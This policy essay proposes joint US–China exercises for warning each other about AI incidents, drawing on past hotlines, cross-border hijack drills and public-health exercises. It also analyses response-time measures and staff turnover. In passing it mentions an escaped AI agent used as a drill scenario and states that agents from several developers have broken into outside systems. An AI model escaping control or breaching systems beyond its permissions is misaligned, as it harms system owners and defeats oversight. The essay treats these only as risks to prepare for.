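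The two sides began to act on those promises at their first meeting, in December 2015, where they wrote guidelines for requests for assistance and decided to hold a tabletop exercise the following spring. Its stated aim was to improve each side's understanding of the other's authorities, processes and procedures, using agreed scenarios about cybercrime and network protection. They held it in April 2016, seven months after the summit. At the next ministerial meeting, in June, they called it useful, decided to hold another and moved ahead with the hotline.

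The governments chose a good objective, modest enough to discuss in a day and useful in real cases. They wanted to find out which Chinese ministry can order a provider to preserve data and what an American prosecutor needs before asking. The AI dialogue could follow the same timetable and hold its first tabletop exercise in April 2027.

The exercise's effects are much harder to establish, because the public summaries list no faults or response times. Chinese hacking of American companies fell around then, but the security firm FireEye dated the start of the decline to 2014, before the agreement. Xi's campaign against corruption, his reorganisation of the armed forces and American threats of sanctions could all explain the decline at least as well as the exercise, which was an afternoon's discussion of procedures.

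The work also ended quietly. The Trump administration replaced the dialogue with a broader one on law enforcement and cybersecurity. It met in October 2017, and both sides said they would keep using the hotline, but the meetings did not become regular. By the end of 2018, US prosecutors had charged two Chinese hackers over a long campaign against technology companies, and American officials were accusing Beijing of breaking the 2015 promise. The two years of meetings had depended heavily on the officials and presidents who wanted them. An AI exercise should therefore produce something that works without the dialogue, such as a tested contact list and a bilingual form kept by the permanent duty desks.

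### Vigilant Eagle

In Vigilant Eagle, American and Russian air forces rehearsed following a hijacked airliner across the border between their countries. A confused handover could lead one country's fighters to approach the other's airspace without explanation.

In the first live version, in August 2010, a chartered jet playing the hijacked aircraft took off from Alaska. American fighters followed it across the Pacific, and controllers then passed it to Russian fighters. The forces later repeated the exercise in the opposite direction. Each side had to tell the other the jet's position, altitude and speed, and who was responsible for it at each moment. Canadian fighters joined in 2013.

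The design suited rivals because the hijacker worked for neither government and threatened both countries, so neither side had to explain its own conduct. The handover was also easy to judge by whether the Russian controllers found the aircraft where the Americans said it would be. An AI drill could copy this by having one team give the other a list of network addresses used by an escaped agent, then checking whether the second team finds the agent's traces in prepared logs.

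The participants showed that they could transfer an aircraft under exercise conditions. No real hijacking has tested the procedure, so there is no evidence on whether it would have worked with a frightened crew, bad weather and politicians intervening by phone. The United States suspended military cooperation with Russia in March 2014, during the seizure of Crimea, which ended the exercise. The danger from hijackers had not changed, but American leaders were unwilling to be seen working with the Russian air force on anything.

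### Exercises outside government

Track 2 dialogues are talks between non-officials, often with their governments' knowledge, that can continue when official contacts stop. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one on AI and international security since 2019, and participants have worked on a shared glossary. In September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Venice called for international agreements on preparing for AI emergencies.

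Talks of this kind have produced shared terms, recommendations and personal contacts. Public reports contain much less about exercises. There seems to be no detailed published account of an AI tabletop exercise that records the decisions of Chinese participants playing their own government. In most published games, Americans or Europeans guess what Beijing would do.

A biological exercise is better documented. In March 2021 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Munich Security Conference ran a tabletop exercise on an engineered strain of monkeypox. The participants, who included George Gao, then head of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention, discussed early warning, national preparation and laboratory oversight. The organisers published the scenario with recommendations.

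The scenario placed its fictional outbreak in mid-2022. When a real outbreak of monkeypox spread in May 2022, Chinese social media users cited the report as evidence that Americans had planned it. The organisers had to explain publicly that the exercise was fictional. Openness about the exercise had made it more useful to other people but also supplied the material for this accusation. An invented AI incident could easily resemble a later real one, since agents from several developers have already broken into outside systems. Rival governments should give each other dated copies of the scenario beforehand and agree on a short statement to release if someone mistakes it for a plan.

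A Track 2 exercise can test scenarios and translations before officials use them, but it can't establish who will answer the telephone, because none of the players is on duty. Officials might attend in a private capacity, but then nobody outside the room would know whether their answers reflected their government's position.

### Four objections

Some officials worry, with some reason, that a joint exercise will show a rival their government's weaknesses. In 2014, when China's navy first took part in RIMPAC, a large American-led naval exercise near Hawaii, it also sent an uninvited surveillance ship. An AI exercise could reveal how long a national technical team takes to read an agent's logs, which systems it can't monitor, or how little a government knows about its own developers. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that how long the US-China channel lasts would depend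 on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

Using an invented company and network removes most of the risk of disclosure, but the players' behaviour still reveals information. If an American team says nothing for three hours, the Chinese team learns something about American procedure. This disclosure is trivial in a contact check but could be serious in a functional exercise with realistic logs, and that seems a decisive reason not to hold such an exercise now.

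Governments can also cancel exercises to punish each other. In 2018 the United States withdrew China's invitation to the RIMPAC naval exercise over China's military build-up in the South China Sea, and in 2022 China cancelled military talks with the United States. A famous annual event is a better target than a fifteen-minute test call between two duty desks, because few people know about the call and losing it would hardly hurt anyone. That is a good reason to keep the first exercises routine and leave them out of summit announcements.

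The organisers might agree that a cancelled drill will not affect the channel itself. Russia and the United States did something similar when they kept notifying each other of missile launches after most other notifications had stopped. Such an agreement is only a promise, but officials who want to keep the channel could cite it.

A third group fears that exercises will lead to limits on AI. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues around AI and Robotics* (2023), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that attempts to control AI through a global authority would be impractical and dangerous. He nevertheless favoured continuous communication among countries and developers. President Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported.

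Beijing has the same fear about Washington. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". They had already learned from export controls on chips that Washington would try to hold back Chinese AI. Fudan University describes how much attention chips received before the leaders' meeting in May 2026.

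Sending a practice alert does not limit anyone's models, but the worry has some basis because some supporters hope that talks will lead further. Abiri argues that the next subject worth discussing is what developers must do before they release a system, and Bessent expects the governments to compare methods of testing before release. The organisers can keep the subjects apart by stating in the invitation that the exercise covers only warnings about incidents, and by leaving export controls, testing requirements and limits on capability off the agenda. Any remaining objection is to the wider dialogue, which will continue or stop regardless of the exercise.

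The last objection is that an exercise gives false comfort. The record of the hotlines supports this objection more strongly than the others. The organisers cannot fully answer it, but they can report publicly how many minutes the desks took to answer a practice message, without claiming that the countries are now safer. They can also make sure that each government keeps planning for a crisis in which the other does not reply.

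### Whether civilians or soldiers should host

Armed forces are staffed around the clock and are used to exercises. They also control some of the most critical systems. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure, both leaders should be told quickly. According to Xinhua's list, the Chinese and American militaries agreed in September to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

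A military host would still be a bad choice for a first AI exercise. An American law from 1999 bars the Defense Department from exchanges with China's armed forces that would create a national security risk by exposing them to certain advanced capabilities. The law exempts search-and-rescue and humanitarian exercises. The two armies practised disaster relief together for years under that exemption, but a discussion of how American specialists investigate a rogue AI agent would not easily fit it. Military talks are also among the first things both governments suspend, and military involvement would encourage each side to suspect that an exercise on accidents was really about attacks.

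Civilian hosts are safer, but Beijing has cut off civilian contacts too. In August 2022 it also suspended talks on climate change and cooperation against drugs. The civilians who currently lead the AI dialogue come from a trade negotiation, so they have authority but no obvious duty desk for AI alerts. The best arrangement is probably for He and Bessent to approve the exercise and the foreign ministries' duty desks to send the messages. The Commerce Department's testing centre and the Cyberspace Administration would supply the technical answers, as Karson and Koh suggest. Military officers could attend as silent observers later, once both sides have seen that the exercise stays on its subject.

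### A first exercise that most of them could accept

Experts disagree about how much is possible. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship allows. China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which leaves little room for cooperation. He still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure.

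The IAPS proposals are more ambitious, because Karson and Koh would start without waiting for good domestic reporting. The standard text form in the later IAPS memo is especially useful between rivals, because the receiver can acknowledge a message at once and consult superiors before giving a substantive reply. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for a habit of talking before an emergency. MacCarthy and Schonander favour regular exchanges between experts over formal negotiation.

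Chinese specialists tend to favour agreeing on a framework before the details. Sun Bingyan of the University of International Relations in Beijing said the two governments should first work out which questions concern AI safety, which concern the regulation of research, and which incidents require a prompt exchange to avoid misjudgement, according to ifeng's *围绕AI议题，中美后续沟通重点是什么？* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, welcomed the summit's emphasis on working-level contacts because they might make stability less dependent on the two leaders.

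None of these people has endorsed a particular exercise. The last column below is an inference from what they have said or written.

| View | Condition or main concern | First exercise it would permit |
|---|---|---|
| Karson and Koh (IAPS) | A channel takes time to build, so start early | A notification drill between the foreign ministries, with technical agencies answering |
| Triolo | Companies must first report to their own governments | A contact check now, and a full drill after domestic rules exist |
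| MacCarthy and Schonander (Brookings) | Delegations must match | A joint review of a past incident by officials and technical experts |
| McGuire | Rivalry leaves little room | A contact check, or a short drill without technical data |
| Thierer (R Street) | No path to global controls | A voluntary contact check with a written limit on its subject |
| Sun, and people close to the Chinese negotiators | Agree on categories before procedures | Separate sorting of the same written cases |

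A contact check would meet almost every condition in the table, and sorting written cases would meet the Chinese request for definitions without waiting for a treaty. Both exercises could be done within a month. Each government would first receive the same ten short cases in both languages, all invented or already public. Its officials would mark each case "warn at once", "warn later" or "do not warn", and add one sentence of explanation. The governments would exchange their answers on the same day.

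If they agree on six of the ten cases, the other four give the next round of the dialogue a much better agenda than "AI risks and benefits". The disagreements may be about facts, such as whether stolen model weights are dangerous without the software to run them. They may also be about interests, if each side wants to hear about the other's failures sooner than it would report its own. The organisers can detect the second kind by including one case twice, with the developer's nationality changed.

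The contact check would follow two weeks later at an agreed hour, with only the neutral acknowledgement. If it works in both directions, the governments could repeat it at an unannounced time and then try one complete practice alert. As in Vigilant Eagle, the attacker in the scenario should be an outsider, so that neither team has to defend a developer from its own country. Criminals in a third country would use a freely downloadable model to attack a shipping company that serves both American and Chinese ports.

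Before the first message, the two sides should also agree on what to do if nobody answers. Otherwise, a call missed because an official forgot to charge a handset could be reported as a diplomatic insult. The caller would try the backup number after an hour, inform the other country's embassy the next morning and say nothing to the press for a week. With these steps agreed, the most likely result of a missed call would be a corrected telephone number.

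## Judging the results and deciding when to repeat

After a pilot, the organisers will have a few response times, some notes on who misunderstood what, and probably feedback forms in which every participant calls the exercise useful. The forms are the easiest evidence to collect but the least informative. Each of the pilot's five aims needs its own measure, and the organisers should set the pass marks before sending the first alert, because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards.

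### A measure for each aim

| Aim | Measure | What would flatter the result |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Share of alerts answered within the agreed time | Staff know when the alert is coming |
| Meaning | Serious errors in the receiver's own written account of the message | The receiver copies the sender's wording |
| Procedure | Median and worst time from the first report to a specialist's reply | The organisers stop the clock at the acknowledgement |
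| Authority | Share of decisions made by someone with the power to make them | Players say that the minister would surely agree |
| Trust | Contacts that the two teams still use for real work six months later | People exchange greetings shortly before the review |

Response times and the share of alerts answered are hard to fake if the alerts are unannounced and each government keeps its own log, because the two logs have to match. Errors of meaning are also hard to hide when the controllers have the original message. Players can more easily exaggerate their authority, so the controllers should ask afterwards which rule or signature gave them that power.

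The organisers should report the median and longest reply times, because an average can hide a serious delay. If eleven replies take six minutes each and the twelfth takes five hours, the mean is about half an hour, which is far from every actual reply time. The median is six minutes and the longest time is five hours. The organisers should also count an unanswered alert as a failure, because leaving it out would make the worst desks look faster.

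The response rate also depends heavily on what counts as a response. In 16 runs of WHO's Exercise Crystal between 2008 and 2024, the organisers reached an average of 99 per cent of participating health contact points by email but only 64 per cent by telephone. In 2024 they reached all 35 by email but only 21 (60 per cent) by telephone, little better than the 57 per cent in the first run. A report that called all 35 "reachable" would be accurate but of little use to someone who had to deliver an urgent warning at night.

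Later contact is an imperfect measure of trust, since people also write to colleagues they distrust. The organisers can also test whether the teams have learned to judge each other by asking each team, before each drill, to predict how long the other will take and which step will cause trouble. If the predictions improve over several drills, the teams are gaining accurate knowledge of each other, even if some of it is unflattering.

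Feedback forms mostly record satisfaction. In the Cook Islands and Mongolia, more than 85 per cent of participants in a pandemic tabletop exercise agreed that they were now better prepared, according to *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*. They may have been right, but they answered before anyone had to use a plan in an emergency. A pilot's organisers should care most about the rating for how well the exercise identified key gaps. Participants rated this lowest in the exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa covered by *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*.

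### How much twelve answered alerts prove

Suppose two governments run 12 drills and the receiving desk answers every one. The observed answer rate is 100 per cent, but a fairly unreliable desk could also have had a lucky run. If the desk's true answer rate is *p*, and the drills are independent, the chance of 12 answers in a row is *p*<sup>12</sup>. The one-sided 95 per cent lower bound is the value of *p* at which such a run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

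*p*<sup>12</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05<sup>1/12</sup> ≈ 0.78

The organisers can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the desk answers at least 78 per cent of alerts of this kind, but they can't rule out that it misses one in five.

| Drills, all answered | Lower bound on the answer rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 6 | 61% |
| 12 | 78% |
| 24 | 88% |
| 59 | 95% |

With one miss in 12 drills, the lower bound on the answer rate falls to 66 per cent. Showing a rate of 95 per cent would then take 93 drills in total, with no further misses.

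The calculation also assumes that each drill is a separate test. Twelve alerts to the same officer in one week are closer to one test repeated 12 times, so the organisers should vary the shift, the day and the person on duty. They should also calculate a separate bound for each direction. If each government answers six alerts, the bound is 61 per cent for each desk, and the organisers should not combine the results to claim 78 per cent.

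A pilot can't realistically show 95 per cent reliability. At one a month, the 59 drills required would take almost five years, and by then many of the participants would have been replaced. Weekly contact checks would reach 59 in about 14 months, but they would show only that someone answers the telephone.

A small number of drills is much more likely to expose common faults than rare ones. If a fault affects one alert in four, 12 independent drills have a 97 per cent chance of exposing it. For a fault that affects one alert in 20, the chance is 46 per cent. So if a pilot exposes no faults, there are probably no common ones, provided that the drills resembled real alerts.

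### Why announced drills flatter the result

Announced drills test the desk at its best, and holding more of them does not correct for this. Suppose a desk answers 98 per cent of alerts during a 40-hour working week and 60 per cent at other times. Drills held only in office hours would suggest near-perfect performance. But real incidents can start at any hour, and if alerts were spread evenly across all 168 hours of the week, the desk would answer about 69 per cent of them.

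American health departments have undergone a more realistic test. *Improving and Enhancing Telephone-based Disease Surveillance Systems in Local Health Departments* (Dausey, Chandra and colleagues, 2007) describes how RAND tested 74 departments, chosen at random within groups based on region and population. Under federal guidance, a trained professional should respond to an urgent disease report within 30 minutes. The directors agreed to the test, but the calls came unannounced from someone posing as a doctor or nurse. HealthDay reported that the researchers made 596 calls between May and October 2006, with five to ten for each department.

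CIDRAP, a news service on infectious diseases, reported that only 31 per cent of the departments met the guideline and that callers took an average of 63 minutes to reach a professional. A single call that took longer than 30 minutes lowered a department's rating, so the test was harder for departments that received more calls. A department with a true success rate of 90 per cent would have a 59 per cent chance of passing all of five calls, but only a 35 per cent chance of passing all of ten. Two governments comparing their desks should therefore send each desk the same number of alerts.

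In RAND's *Live Operators Crucial Factor for Public Health Department Disease-Reporting Hotlines* (2008), the strongest predictor of a good result was whether a live person answered the first call, and automated systems did badly outside business hours. RAND treats the departments that succeeded as evidence that others could do the same. For AI alerts, the finding supports using a desk that already has staff at night.

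Governments can run a drill without warning, but they can't disguise it as a real alert, because the message has to carry the word "EXERCISE". The label may make an officer relax, or put the message aside for something real. The measured time is therefore only an estimate of how quickly the desk would handle a genuine alert.

### Whether exercises improve later performance

The research gives much better evidence about how people feel after an exercise than about what they do in the next emergency. One reason is that large emergencies are too rare for researchers to test statistically what predicts a good response, as *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* explains.

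Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026), in *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, found 13 suitable studies among about 2,700 records. Where the studies gave a number of participants, it ranged from 12 to 230. Only one was a randomised trial, with 83 paramedic students in Thailand, and it followed them for a week. The reviewers sorted the outcomes into levels, and a study could count at more than one:

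| What the study measured | Studies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Participants' reactions, such as satisfaction | 10 |
| What they had learned | 10 |
| How well they performed inside the exercise | 8 |
| What they later did at work | 2 |
| Results for the organisation or its patients | 3 |

An earlier review by Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, was no more encouraging. It included 15 studies, ten of which described a single exercise. Most of the studies relied on participants' answers and the organisers' reflections. The reviewers call the exercises' effect on real emergencies "an underdeveloped area of research".

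Only one of the 13 studies in the 2026 review followed people into a real mass-casualty attack, and it is the most useful of them. In March 2017, health workers in Manchester took part in two exercises, a tabletop called Elsa and a real-time simulation called Socrates. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 86 health workers, almost all of whom had responded to that attack, and interviews with 21 of them. Of the 86 surveyed, 36 had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not.

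People who had taken part in exercises rated their own training higher than those who had not (3.61 against 3.06), a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.001). This was the only clear difference among 18 comparisons. The two groups gave almost the same ratings for their personal performance (4.06 and 3.94) and their organisation's command and coordination (4.33 and 4.30). About nine in ten people in each group said their role had been clear.

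The exercises may still have improved performance. People rated themselves, and several interviewees said that colleagues who had missed the exercises benefited from working beside those who had attended, which would narrow the gap between the groups. But I don't think the survey supports the paper's claim of "strong objective evidence", because nobody measured performance independently.

The interviews contain better evidence because they describe specific changes. Staff had fixed problems with the blood supply after the Socrates exercise. One responder had learned to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries and did so on the night of the attack. Managers also used a draft plan for distributing patients among hospitals, and one interviewee said they would not have dared to without Socrates. The Manchester Arena Inquiry later accepted that this plan had worked well, although it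 was concerned about how long patients took to reach hospital. The inquiry's finding is independent support for the plan, but only the interviewee linked its use to the exercise.

The police and fire services had also held exercises, with a much worse outcome. In May 2016 they rehearsed an attack on a Manchester shopping centre in Exercise Winchester Accord. The police duty officer was overwhelmed, according to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response 'overburdened by number of tasks'*. A year later, 26 minutes after the real explosion, the duty officer was struggling with too many roles and hard to reach by telephone. He told the inquiry that he had not been overwhelmed, but its chair, Sir John Saunders, concluded that he "simply had too much to do". Evaluators therefore have good reason not to rely on a responder's own account of his performance.

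The Independent's *Manchester Arena inquiry* reported that firefighters arrived an hour and a half late in the 2016 exercise and took more than two hours to reach the Arena after the actual attack. Greater Manchester Police later admitted that it had not acted on what it learned from earlier exercises. The hospitals had practised more recently, which may explain some of the contrast, but they had also made changes between the exercise and the attack, while the police had left a known weakness in place.

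Cyber exercises have produced less evidence about real incidents. Biege, Brockhoff and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed 105 studies of cyber incident response and were still classifying the factors that might matter. The most detailed recent work on exercises is by Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*. It covers 76 learners, mostly students, who worked in 23 teams across five sessions of about 90 minutes in the Czech Republic and Estonia.

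The researchers compared the kind of thinking each task required with the kind that appeared in the team's emails. For example, a task might call for a judgement when the team's emails only acknowledged a message. Each one-point increase in mismatch, on a scale from zero to two, reduced the odds of completing the task by about 35 per cent, but mismatch explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in success. The result is harder to interpret because the researchers scored missing emails as the worst mismatch, even though some simple tasks needed no email.

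A statistical model using the text of the emails and the computer logs did better. Given one completed task and one failed task, it would pick the completed one about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers predicted success within the exercise, not in a later attack, and they can't say what caused it. The practical lesson for an AI pilot is to keep every message and the time it was sent, so that the controllers can check whether a specialist who received a difficult question answered it or only acknowledged it.

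### How quickly the contacts disappear

When people change jobs, they take some of what they gained from a pilot with them. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of the staff on each side leave every year and that departures are independent. A working contact lasts only if both people stay, and the chance of that is 0.75 × 0.75, or 56 per cent, after one year and 32 per cent after two. Half of the original pairs would be gone after about 14 months.

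An exercise held every two years would therefore begin with about a third of its old pairs intact, compared with 56 per cent for a yearly exercise and 75 per cent for one held every six months. Organisers should use their own turnover rates in the calculation, since diplomats on fixed postings may leave much sooner than engineers.

Sending a second person from each office helps considerably. If two people from each office take part and all four meet, the chance that each office still has at least one of them is 88 per cent after a year and 65 per cent after two. This assumes colleagues don't leave together, as they might after a reorganisation.

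A telephone number that belongs to a post still works after these departures. Permission to reply should also come with the post, so that a new officer can use the channel on the first day. A departing official can pass on some of the working relationship by introducing the successor in a short call, followed by a contact check within a week or two.

Skills may fade even when nobody leaves. The Manchester attack came less than two months after the exercises, and one responder, who described having "just kind of then worked like clockwork", wasn't sure it would have gone the same way after six months. Nobody has measured how fast officials forget an AI alert procedure. Until someone does, a monthly contact check, a notification drill every six months and a yearly tabletop exercise seem a sensible schedule for two governments with enough staff. If they don't have enough, they should cut the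 tabletop before the contact checks.

### Repeat, enlarge, redesign or stop

The next decision depends on whether the faults are gone, and an official's note that someone has "addressed" a fault isn't enough to show that. One successful call is enough to confirm a corrected telephone number, but an intermittent fault needs repeated tests. If a desk used to miss one alert in four, it would pass a single retest 75 per cent of the time without any repair. Its chance of passing every retest by luck would fall below 5 per cent only after 11 retests.

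Someone who didn't make the repair should run the retest, without warning and with a different scenario. After the Manchester Arena attack, the city's emergency services set up a shared radio channel that their control rooms test three times a day, according to Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service. They also gave the other services a dedicated line to the police duty officer and held a no-notice exercise that November. The radio checks are good for finding a broken channel. The dedicated line is only a partial solution, because an officer with too much to do may still not answer it. A proper retest would give the officer a full workload to show which tasks get done.

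After the retests, the two directors can decide what to do next. No research supports exact thresholds, so the ones below are a starting point.

| Decision | Result that would justify it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | The drill exposed faults that both sides have since repaired, or there were too few runs to judge | The same exercise, with the roles swapped and at a less convenient hour |
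| Enlarge | Two drills in a row, at least one unannounced, reached a specialist in the agreed time without a serious misunderstanding, and every earlier fault passed its retest | One addition, such as a real developer or a third government |
| Redesign | The exercise couldn't answer its question, for example because everyone knew the time or nobody with authority came | A new design that tests the same procedure |
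| Stop | A serious fault survives two rounds because nobody will repair it, or one side repeatedly fails to answer and won't discuss why | A pause, with written conditions for starting again |

Two governments should enlarge an exercise when they have a question that needs more participants. A good result alone is a weak reason. RAND's telephone tests began with 19 health departments, and the researchers expanded them because the departments had performed very differently and a larger random sample could help explain why. Similarly, if two governments want to know whether a developer can deliver its logs within an hour, they should add a developer. They should repeat the small drill rather than enlarge it only for a more impressive announcement.

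If participants in the first exercise answer every alert within three minutes and misread nothing, the procedure may be excellent, or the test may have been too easy and need a redesign. The organisers can easily find out by sending the next alert on a Sunday night.

It is hardest to stop repeating an exercise when people like taking part but don't like dealing with the faults it reveals. If a legal adviser still hasn't drafted the permission to share network addresses after two rounds, a third will reveal the same gap and take up time the adviser could spend on the draft. The governments can pause the exercises until someone signs the permission, while keeping the incident channel open and the monthly contact checks running.
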